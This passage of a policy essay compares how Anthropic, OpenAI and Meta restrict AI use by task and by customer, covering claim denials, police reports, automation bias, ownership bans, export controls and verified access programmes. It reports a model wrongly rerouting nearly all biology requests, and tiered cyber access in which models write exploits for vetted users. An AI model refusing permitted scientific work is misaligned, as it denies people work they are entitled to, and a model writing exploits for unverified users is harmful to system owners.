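| Explain a doctor's refusal to a member by phone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Reject claims above an annual limit | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
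| Approve a claim in full | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approve part of a claim | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deny a claim as medically unnecessary | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The tests give the same result only for the payments to hospitals, the partial approval and the denial. The table has no column for human review because the insurer could add a reviewer to any of the eight tasks.

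The file summary passes most of the tests, and Anthropic treats it as internal work, even though writing it involves deciding which details matter. If the model leaves out a failed course of physiotherapy, the doctor may conclude that the patient has not yet tried the cheaper treatment.

When a model rejects insurance claims above an annual limit, the member loses money and nobody looks at the claim, yet Anthropic requires neither review nor disclosure because the model only applies a formula. This is reasonable if the limit is clear and the arithmetic is right. It is less so if the insurer has put a medical judgement into the formula, such as allowing six physiotherapy sessions for every back injury, because then neither the model nor a person assesses the individual patient.

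The fraud ranking could violate a different rule. Anthropic forbids rating individuals' trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent, although it allows fraud detection that people have agreed to. An insurer could probably rank claims by billing errors, but it would need to tell its members if it scored them for honesty.

Under OpenAI's rule, the insurer would need a reviewer for the partial approval and the denial, and probably for the full approval and the annual limit. The file summary might not need a separate review, since a doctor reads it before deciding.

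Annex III of the EU AI Act covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the European Commission's draft describes the list as exhaustive. The list does not include a private insurer's decisions on claims, so denying a claim may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. This could change if the insurer were running a public health scheme for the state. Setting a member's premium is on the list, and a system that built a health profile of the member to help an underwriter set the premium could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks.

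### Does preparatory work shape decisions?

All these tests are based on the assumption that preparing for a decision carries less risk than making it. Police reports are a good way to check this assumption, because a report decides nothing by itself, but prosecutors and judges rely on it. Ferguson (2024), a law professor, argued in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that these reports influence charges, bail and plea bargains, often without the officer testifying.

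Axon, which makes body cameras, began selling Draft One in 2024. The program uses an OpenAI model to draft a police report from the camera's audio, and the officer then edits and signs it. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of AI report drafting that covered 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized American police department. Officers with the tool took about as long to finish their reports as officers without it. The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether the drafts changed the content of the reports or what prosecutors did with them.

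Other evidence on the drafts is more limited. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept reports written with AI. It described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. This case shows that a signed report can contain such an error, but not how often this happens. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* that the program did not keep the original draft. A defence lawyer therefore could not tell which sentences came from the officer, and researchers would struggle to measure how much officers change the drafts.

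An experiment outside policing gives more direct evidence that a draft can influence its editor. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people whether social media is good for society. Some wrote a short post with a model set up to favour one side. These participants argued the model's side more often in their posts, and a later survey found that their opinions had also moved towards it. A police officer's memory of an actual event may be harder to shift than an opinion about social media, but the officer is often tired and wants to finish the report, which may make the draft more influential.

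Anthropic probably allows drafting police reports on the same terms as summarizing them. OpenAI's approval rule for law enforcement covers drafting them, a preparatory task that a test based on final decisions would not cover.

A dispute over nursing care shows how an estimate meant to inform a decision can effectively determine it. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth said the program was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In 2023, reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimates. If their account is right, staff had almost no discretion to depart from those estimates.

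Families who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, although very few patients appealed and those who did probably had stronger cases. A US Senate subcommittee (2024) found in *Refusal of Recovery* that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The timing suggests automation may have contributed to the rise, but other changes at the company could also explain it.

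### Does review catch the model's mistakes?

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on a human reviewer for tasks that count as high-risk. Experiments suggest that reviewers often follow wrong advice, even in their own field.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had chosen incorrect ratings for 12 of the images. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

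| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, which supports requiring reviewers to be qualified. But even the very experienced readers were wrong on more than half of the images where the system's suggestion was wrong. The study was small, and readers who saw that many errors in daily practice might learn to distrust the system. With a more accurate system, though, reviewers may stop looking for mistakes because they rarely see one.

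Results are more mixed across a larger body of research. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Review is therefore most useful where the reviewer is better at the task than the model, and it may become less useful as models improve. It can still serve other purposes, such as giving the affected person somebody to hold responsible.

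The reviewers in those studies at least looked at the case, but some insurance reviewers did not, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023). Cigna used a system that compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company considered acceptable. When they did not match, a doctor could sign the denial without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

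Cigna replied that the system sped up payments for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, since the system checked claims only after treatment, although this could still leave patients with the bill.

The system was a simple matching program, not a language model, which makes it a hard case for Anthropic's policy. An insurer that had Claude do the same matching could claim exemption from review on the grounds that Claude was applying a fixed rule, without judgement about the individual. But Anthropic also lists "medical-necessity determination" as high-risk. The high-risk classification is more convincing when the insurer tells the patient that a treatment was unnecessary, because that is a conclusion about the patient. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by limiting the fixed-rule exclusion to rules that can be written without medical or other professional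 judgement.

### Stronger review and other replies

Developers have good reasons to leave some preparatory work unrestricted. If every summary that influenced a decision needed its own review, a doctor would have to read the whole file to check the summary, which would leave little point in having it. Human assistants also leave things out of summaries. Neither the police trial nor the mammography experiment compared an AI's summary with a clerk's, so neither shows that AI makes this part of the work worse.

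In its principles for national security work, OpenAI says human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. It promises to consider whether a system allows such judgement. These principles apply to national security and law enforcement partners, whereas OpenAI's general usage policy requires only "human review" from an insurer.

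Anthropic's "meaningfully review" is stronger, but Anthropic does not say how long a review should take or what the reviewer must read. A doctor with the right licence and the power to reverse a denial would meet the stated qualifications even if they spent only 1.2 seconds on each claim. Anthropic would have to argue that such a review was not meaningful. That argument seems right, but a customer could not learn from the policy how much review is enough.

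Some changes to how people review AI suggestions do help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 participants, found that designs that made people think before accepting a suggestion, for example by giving their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these designs less, so staff given a choice might pick less effective ones.

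California has written stronger requirements into law. Since January 2025, a licensed doctor or another competent health professional must make any denial based on medical necessity, taking the patient's own circumstances into account. A law passed in October 2025 requires police officers to disclose the use of AI in their reports and verify the contents. Their agencies must keep the first draft, which the defence can compare with the signed version. Developers could ask the same of customers who use a model for drafting, without treating each draft as a decision.

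In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safe. He proposed that a government agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

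An insurer could gather such evidence by slipping claims with known errors into its doctors' queue and counting how many they catch. Acting on a bad result would be expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 80 doctors working full time for the two months. To avoid that expense, an insurer might prefer to pay small claims automatically, which Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions allows.

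## Which customers are excluded whatever they do?

Developers exclude some customers whatever the task, because of where they are, who owns them, whether they compete with the developer, or whether they pass access on to others. For example, if a Shanghai company bought most of the shares in an Irish health insurer, the insurer could no longer use Claude to summarise a patient's file, or even to add up its own electricity bills. Anthropic would refuse service because of the owner, so the exclusion would cover backend work as well as decisions.

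### Location

Anthropic offers service only in the countries and regions on its published list, so a country is excluded until Anthropic adds it. Its commercial terms require customers to comply with this list. Customers must also apply the rule to their own users, so a German firm whose app runs on Claude breaks the policy if it serves people in Moscow.

OpenAI also has a list of supported countries, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used to access or offer its services elsewhere. In June 2024 it told developers in unsupported places, including China, that it would start blocking their traffic the next month. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service had not changed and that eligible customers in China could still use the same models through data centres abroad.

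Some exclusions by location reflect the developer's own legal risk. Meta's Llama 4 licence withholds rights to the models from people who live in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. The exclusion does not extend to end users, so a French shopper may use an American firm's app that runs on Llama 4.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can easily avoid a rule about location by opening an office somewhere else. Anthropic said in September 2025 that companies from restricted regions were still reaching its services, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, mentioned a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

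Anthropic responded by barring any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. It said this included entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The general test is therefore control, which includes majority ownership. According to The Decoder, the rule also covers organisations that use Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic's wording applies to owners in any country not on its list of supported countries, though press reports concentrated on four that the United States treats as adversaries.

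When a customer is owned by another company, the 2025 threshold depends on where the owner is headquartered, not on who its shareholders are. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has said that global investors hold about 60% of its shares, but a Singapore subsidiary in which it holds a majority would still be excluded because ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing.

Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Companies under the control of authoritarian states can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.
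- A subsidiary could use Claude to develop products that end up serving a hostile military or intelligence service.
- A subsidiary could copy Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and its parent could then compete with American and allied companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic restated the rule alongside its new usage policy, with effect from 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) summarises the current wording as excluding any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. The 2025 announcement was less explicit, mentioning only companies as majority owners. Under the newer wording, a Dublin start-up that is 70% owned by an individual in Shanghai is clearly excluded.

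Just before that date, Russian media reported the restated rule as a new ban on Russian companies' employees abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's supported regions page with the version from May and found no change. By Meduza's reading, the rules exclude companies registered in an unsupported region and their employees, even those working in a supported country. For example, an analyst in a Russian bank's Berlin office could not use Claude for work, but it is less clear whether she could use a personal account at home to plan a holiday.

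### Working through a chain of holdings

Indirect ownership is harder to measure than it sounds. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 60% of a Dublin firm that makes booking software for dentists. Independent investors own the rest of the Singapore and Dublin companies.

One method is to multiply the shares along the chain. Parent then owns 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the Dublin firm, which is well under the threshold. The other method is to ask at each link whether one owner has a majority. Parent can outvote Holding's other owners, and Holding can outvote the Dublin firm's other owners, so Parent can decide what the Dublin firm does. Under this method, all of Holding's 60% counts as Parent's.

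The two methods' results differ more as the chain gets longer. With four links of 60% each, Parent's multiplied share falls to about 13%, but Parent still controls the company at the end.

The US Treasury uses the second method for financial sanctions. Under its 2014 guidance, a company counts as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Anthropic did not choose between the methods in its 2025 announcement, but the second better fits its stated concern about control. The table applies Anthropic's rule to several ways of owning the Dublin firm.

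| Who owns the Dublin firm | Multiplied share held from China | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent owns 60% of Holding, which owns 60% | 36% | Excluded | Parent controls both links |
| Parent owns 40% of Holding, which owns all of it | 40% | Probably open | Parent cannot outvote Holding's other owners if they act together |
| Parent and a French company own half each | 50% | Unclear | Half is not "more than 50%", but Parent may have a casting vote |
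| Three unconnected Shenzhen companies own 20% each | 60% | Probably excluded | Together they hold a majority, though none of them has control |
| Parent owns 30% and appoints most of the directors | 30% | Excluded | Parent has control without a majority |
| Parent owns no shares but has lent the firm most of its money | 0% | Unclear | A lender can have great influence over a borrower |

The ownership percentage alone decides few of these cases. A fixed threshold is useful because customers can check whether they exceed it, but owners can also arrange their holdings to stay under it. A parent company with a 51% stake could sell one percentage point to a friendly investor and keep running the firm. Anthropic's control test would still cover that arrangement, but Anthropic could apply it only if it found out.

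### Checking who owns a customer

Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check ownership. A developer could ask each business customer for a chart of its owners and a signed declaration, and check both against company registers. Britain has a public register of people who hold more than 25% of a company. Other registers are less open. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule giving the general public access to information on companies' ultimate owners. Developers can also buy ownership data from the screening firms that banks use.

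Each method can miss the real owner. A register may list a nominee, who holds shares on somebody else's behalf, and a customer can lie in a declaration. A firm may also get a new parent company after passing the check, so the developer has to repeat the check or require customers to report a sale.

The checks that users have publicly described verify individuals, not companies. Anthropic began introducing them in April 2026. Techzine reported that a privacy policy effective from July allowed Anthropic to ask Free, Pro and Max users for identity documents and biometric data, and that the change did not apply to business subscriptions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), access from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale can lead to a check.

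One user said Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport and later revoked access. Another passed a review on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others with Chinese passports kept using Claude. Anthropic had released no totals by then, so these reports don't establish how often it closes accounts or why. A passport is weak evidence for this rule because it shows citizenship, while the exclusions depend on where a person is, where their employer is registered and who controls that employer. According to Meduza's summary, a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French bakery belongs to none of the excluded groups.

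### Rivals and very large companies

Developers mostly restrict competitors through rules about use. Anthropic (2024) barred customers on Google's cloud from using Claude to build a competing product or service, or to train competing models, without its approval. Its current usage policy bans using outputs to train any AI model without authorisation. Read literally, this ban also applies to a hospital that uses outputs to train a small program to sort its appointment letters.

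OpenAI's ban is narrower in one way, because it covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own. It specifically forbids customers from using OpenAI's models to write training tasks, score another model's answers or filter training data for such a model. A data-labelling firm would break the rule by having GPT rank answers for a rival laboratory, even if the firm trains nothing itself. OpenAI's reason is that training on outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is real, but the ban applies regardless of the rival's safeguards, so even a competitor with excellent ones would need an exception in its contract.

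Twice in 2025, Anthropic restricted access for a competitor or a company close to one. In June it sharply reduced access for Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Wired reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The Windsurf decision came closer to a pure customer-based restriction, because it followed a change in the customer's prospective owner rather than in how the customer used Claude.

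Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a special licence for Llama, which it can refuse at its sole discretion. Unlike a ban on competing, this condition depends on a company's size. Meta counts the users of all the products of a company and its affiliates, including products that have nothing to do with Llama, so a messaging company with 800 million users would need a licence even to translate its staff newsletter with Llama. But Meta counts users in the month before it releases a version of Llama. A company with 600 million users at that point can grow to a billion and keep using that version, though it would need permission for the next one.

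The condition affects only a few companies, most of them large enough to train their own models. It means Meta does not have to supply its biggest rivals for free, while start-ups that compete with Meta can still use Llama. Safety is not an obvious reason for the condition, since a small company can misuse a model just as badly as a large one.

### Services that pass on access

A developer can enforce exclusions only if it knows who the customer is, and an intermediary can hide that. A model router, for example, sends each user's request to one of several developers' models. The developer receives all of these requests from the router's account, so it may not be able to tell a student in Lisbon from a state-owned company in Moscow.

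Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required such platforms to get approval, a requirement based on the customer's position in the supply chain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI named routers and AI gateways as examples. An approved service must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align enforcement across its services. OpenAI says the requirement is meant to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models.

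The rule does not affect a tax app that uses GPT to explain a form. It is harder to apply to products that offer both direct access to a model and features of their own. A coding program, for example, might let users choose among ten models and type in any request, while also giving them an editor and a way to test their code. Its maker could argue that the model is integrated into the product, and OpenAI could reply that users are talking directly to its model. The exemption covers an application that merely uses a model "to power its features or functionality", which leaves unclear how much a product must add of its own to qualify.

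Anthropic's usage policy does not have the same approval clause, but it bans reselling or proxying Claude "through unauthorized means", for example through services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is being used. Someone who rents out Max subscriptions in a country Anthropic does not support breaks both this rule and the rule on regions.

OpenAI's approval rule could let it block excluded customers without checking each one itself, because the router can check them. However, OpenAI's usage policy has no ownership test. A Singapore subsidiary barred from Claude because its parent is in Shenzhen would not be barred from GPT under that policy alone, although OpenAI can withhold access where it reasonably thinks protection requires it.

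### End uses and end users in export control

Governments faced the same choice long before AI developers did. US export controls restrict some goods based on what they are and where they are going. Further rules depend on who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the goods.

An end-use rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item will be used for a named purpose, such as building missiles or chemical weapons. It can apply even to items that normally need no licence. An end-user rule requires a licence because of who will receive the item. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names such organisations on its Entity List, and exporters need a licence to send many of them even ordinary American goods. The "end user" here is the organisation that finally receives the goods, so it is often closer to an AI developer's customer than to the person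 typing into an app.

The regulations also combine use-based and customer-based restrictions. An exporter needs a licence to send certain items to some countries if either the use or the buyer is military, so an army's order for a civilian purpose may need one too.

Exporters cannot avoid these rules by not asking questions, because the regulations treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. BIS also publishes a list of warning signs. One is an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery, which is suspicious only because the purchase doesn't fit the buyer.

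The November 2026 rule on remote access applies this approach to AI chips. Export rules had limited shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre outside China. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Anthropic's reason for considering more than a subsidiary's address is similar.

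Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the measure as an end-use control. It applies to advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

A data centre in Malaysia might rent a large block of chips to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. The regulated use is running the chips in a data centre that serves such a company, so the rule counts as an end-use control even though it depends on who the customer is. This makes it a mixed restriction, like a ban on facial recognition by police. The data centre might not need a licence if the company rented only a little computing power, but it would need one for a large amount, whether the company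 was designing a cancer drug or a missile.

The BIS parent test is similar to Anthropic's, but it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, while Anthropic's depends on majority ownership and control. An Irish firm owned by an individual living in Shanghai would be excluded from Claude, but it might have no parent company in China and so fall outside the BIS test. BIS also requires a licence, which the government can grant, whereas Anthropic's 2025 announcement mentioned no way to apply for an exception.

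The same November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion to a forbidden destination. It exempts qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

### Is it reasonable to exclude harmless users?

The argument for excluding some customers outright begins with the fact that a developer cannot tell from a request how the result will be used. A request to speed up image-processing code looks the same whether the code will inspect car parts or guide a drone. Even if the customer is honest about its current purpose, the result can be put to another use later. A machine tool sold to a tractor factory can later move to an arms factory, and software that a subsidiary writes with Claude can be copied to its parent in seconds. If the developer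 cannot track where the software goes, refusing the customer may be the only restriction that works.

This argument is strongest where the owner could benefit from almost anything the subsidiary learns. A Chinese AI laboratory's office in Singapore could use ordinary-looking conversations as training data, and Anthropic's ban on this would help only if somebody noticed. The argument is much weaker for the Dublin firm that handles dental bookings. A government might order its parent to hand over data, but the firm would have little of military value to give. Anthropic's announcement included no figures or examples of subsidiaries misusing Claude, so it is hard to judge how many customers resemble the laboratory rather than the dental firm.

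Exclusions by identity can also affect many people they don't target when the developer cannot identify people reliably. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic nonetheless switched both models off for everyone, saying that the order's scope left it no choice.

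That was a government order, and citizenship is a broader criterion than any in Anthropic's own policy. Still, Americans also lost access because Anthropic said it could not comply without shutting everyone out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on AI users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower exclusion but would require collecting identity documents from people who have done nothing wrong.

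Excluded customers can also switch to other developers. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and acknowledged that some business would probably go to competitors. Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion at the time, so the loss would have been a few per cent of revenue.

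In RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, expected only a modest commercial effect because the companies concerned were already choosing Chinese models. If he is right, the rule both costs Anthropic less and deprives those companies of less. The Decoder similarly suggested that the ban might matter in China only once American developers could train models on a much larger scale than Chinese chips allow.

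The exclusion has more effect if other developers adopt it. Cook called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company and expected people to ask whether others should follow. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the case but that China opposed politicising technology and trade.

An ownership rule also misses some of the people it is meant to stop. A Canadian consultancy with Canadian owners could take a contract from the Chinese military, and its ownership would not reveal this. Anthropic would have to rely on its bans on weapons work and surveillance, which apply to every customer. For the dental firm, Anthropic could make an exception after checking its business, much as verified access programmes let security researchers do work that developers otherwise block. Each exception would take staff time, and a small booking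 company might not bring in enough revenue to pay for it.

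## Which customers are allowed more than others?

Security teams and biologists can apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's verified access programmes for help that the models would refuse to anyone else. The usage policy still applies to them in full, and only the model's automatic blocks change. Anthropic and Meta have gone further for some government customers by changing their usage policies.

### Why the request alone is not enough

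Suppose someone gives Claude the code of a hospital's appointment system and asks for any flaw that would let an outsider read patient records. The hospital's security team would want to fix the flaw and a thief would want to exploit it, but their requests can be identical, and so can the correct answer.

Anthropic's usage policy separates security testers from thieves by authorisation. It bans finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's permission, but allows security research on systems the user owns, with the owner's authorisation, or within a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. This use-based restriction is hard to apply because Claude is shown the code but not a tester's contract with a hospital, and a thief can claim to have such a contract. A developer that judges only the request must either help both the tester and the thief or block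 both.

Biology raises the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic adds that skilled people with harmful aims know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

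Checking the customer gives the developer more evidence, although that evidence is indirect. A qualified tester can still attack a company that never hired them, so the programmes also monitor customers after approving them.

### Getting into Anthropic's cyber programme

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026. Customers do not need the programme to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts. They may need it for penetration testing (simulating an attack with the owner's permission) or for writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in).

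| Tier | Examples of the work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

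Every applicant needs a paid account and must describe their security work. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Organisations must also attest to their own security. Even for Defense Access, staff must use multi-factor authentication, and the organisation must replace its API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login methods and stop accepting long-lived keys. Without these controls, an attacker could bypass the identity check by stealing an approved account.

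Red Team Access requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. A company that tests its own systems must also show an established security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its testers' skill. A testing firm can instead rely on one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client document.

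Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Most grid operators need only the defensive tier, so running a power grid is not enough on its own.

In October, Anthropic said it was more cautious with applicants that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers whether a state could compel an applicant to share its access. The usage policy excludes no industry, but Anthropic might still turn down a firm that makes phone-hacking tools for police, even if the firm has never broken the policy. A ministry that wants to test its own network can apply as a government red team.

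### What approval changes

Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards. An approved penetration tester who asks how to make a flu virus spread faster gets the same treatment as anyone else. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it fails), damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. It warns that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

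By default, approval covers only security work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells to clients. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff run Claude and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. It also accepts some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts. Such products could extend an approved firm's privileges to people Anthropic has never checked.

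Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse and have people review automatic safety warnings. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention for internal work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may remove a firm that serves clients without approval.

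The penalty for exceeding the user limits is more mechanical. If a company with Red Team Access adds a 76th user through Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until the company is back within its limit. Unsuccessful applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access as of May: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a small group. OpenAI has since released newer models, but the post is still useful because it compares how different levels respond to the same request.

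The user asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. With default safeguards, the system flagged the request or offered safer help, such as a tool for detecting vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asked to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local server.

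The published exchange contains no proof that the user owned the web address. OpenAI relied on other measures to establish ownership, including stronger verification, limits on the approved use and monitoring for misuse. Its rule for verified defenders still prohibited exploiting third parties' systems, so a customer who used the exploit on a stranger's website would have broken that rule.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, approved customers mostly get fewer refusals from much the same system. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anthropic restricts Fable with safeguards in risky areas and offers Mythos to vetted customers.

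Approved customers also include governments. By July 2026, OpenAI had set up cyber access partnerships with EU institutions and eight countries, including Japan, Poland and Canada, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only roughly 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model's hacking ability too risky for general release. The organisations could use it to look for flaws in important software before attackers obtained similar models.

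By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

Anthropic then added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A customer's need for protection doesn't show how far Anthropic can trust it, so each new partner also had to meet security requirements before receiving access.

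The US government also gained influence over who had access. Its export order in June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic then restored the model to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. In October, Anthropic said it would move Glasswing members into Specialized Access without reviewing them again for its current models.

### Verified biologists

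When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests, which an automatic classifier detected and passed to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and found in its own tests that biology-related rerouting fell by about 85%. Anthropic did not say how many requests either version rerouted by mistake, so the figure doesn't measure the change in wrongful rerouting. Anthropic still deliberately rerouted professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design away from Fable 5.

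Anthropic kept biologists and chemists on its less capable Opus models even when it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. Meanwhile, it worked with the US government on a way to give biologists and chemists access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic had made similar exceptions on a small scale in 2025, when it exempted some users from the classifiers that restricted its models' output. It first checked manually that their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected information well.

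OpenAI asks applicants for biology access to verify their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. It also requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A vaccine institute that asks how a virus grows would meet this test, but a furniture company asking the same question probably would not. On a page about special access for life science research, OpenAI says it also considers biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

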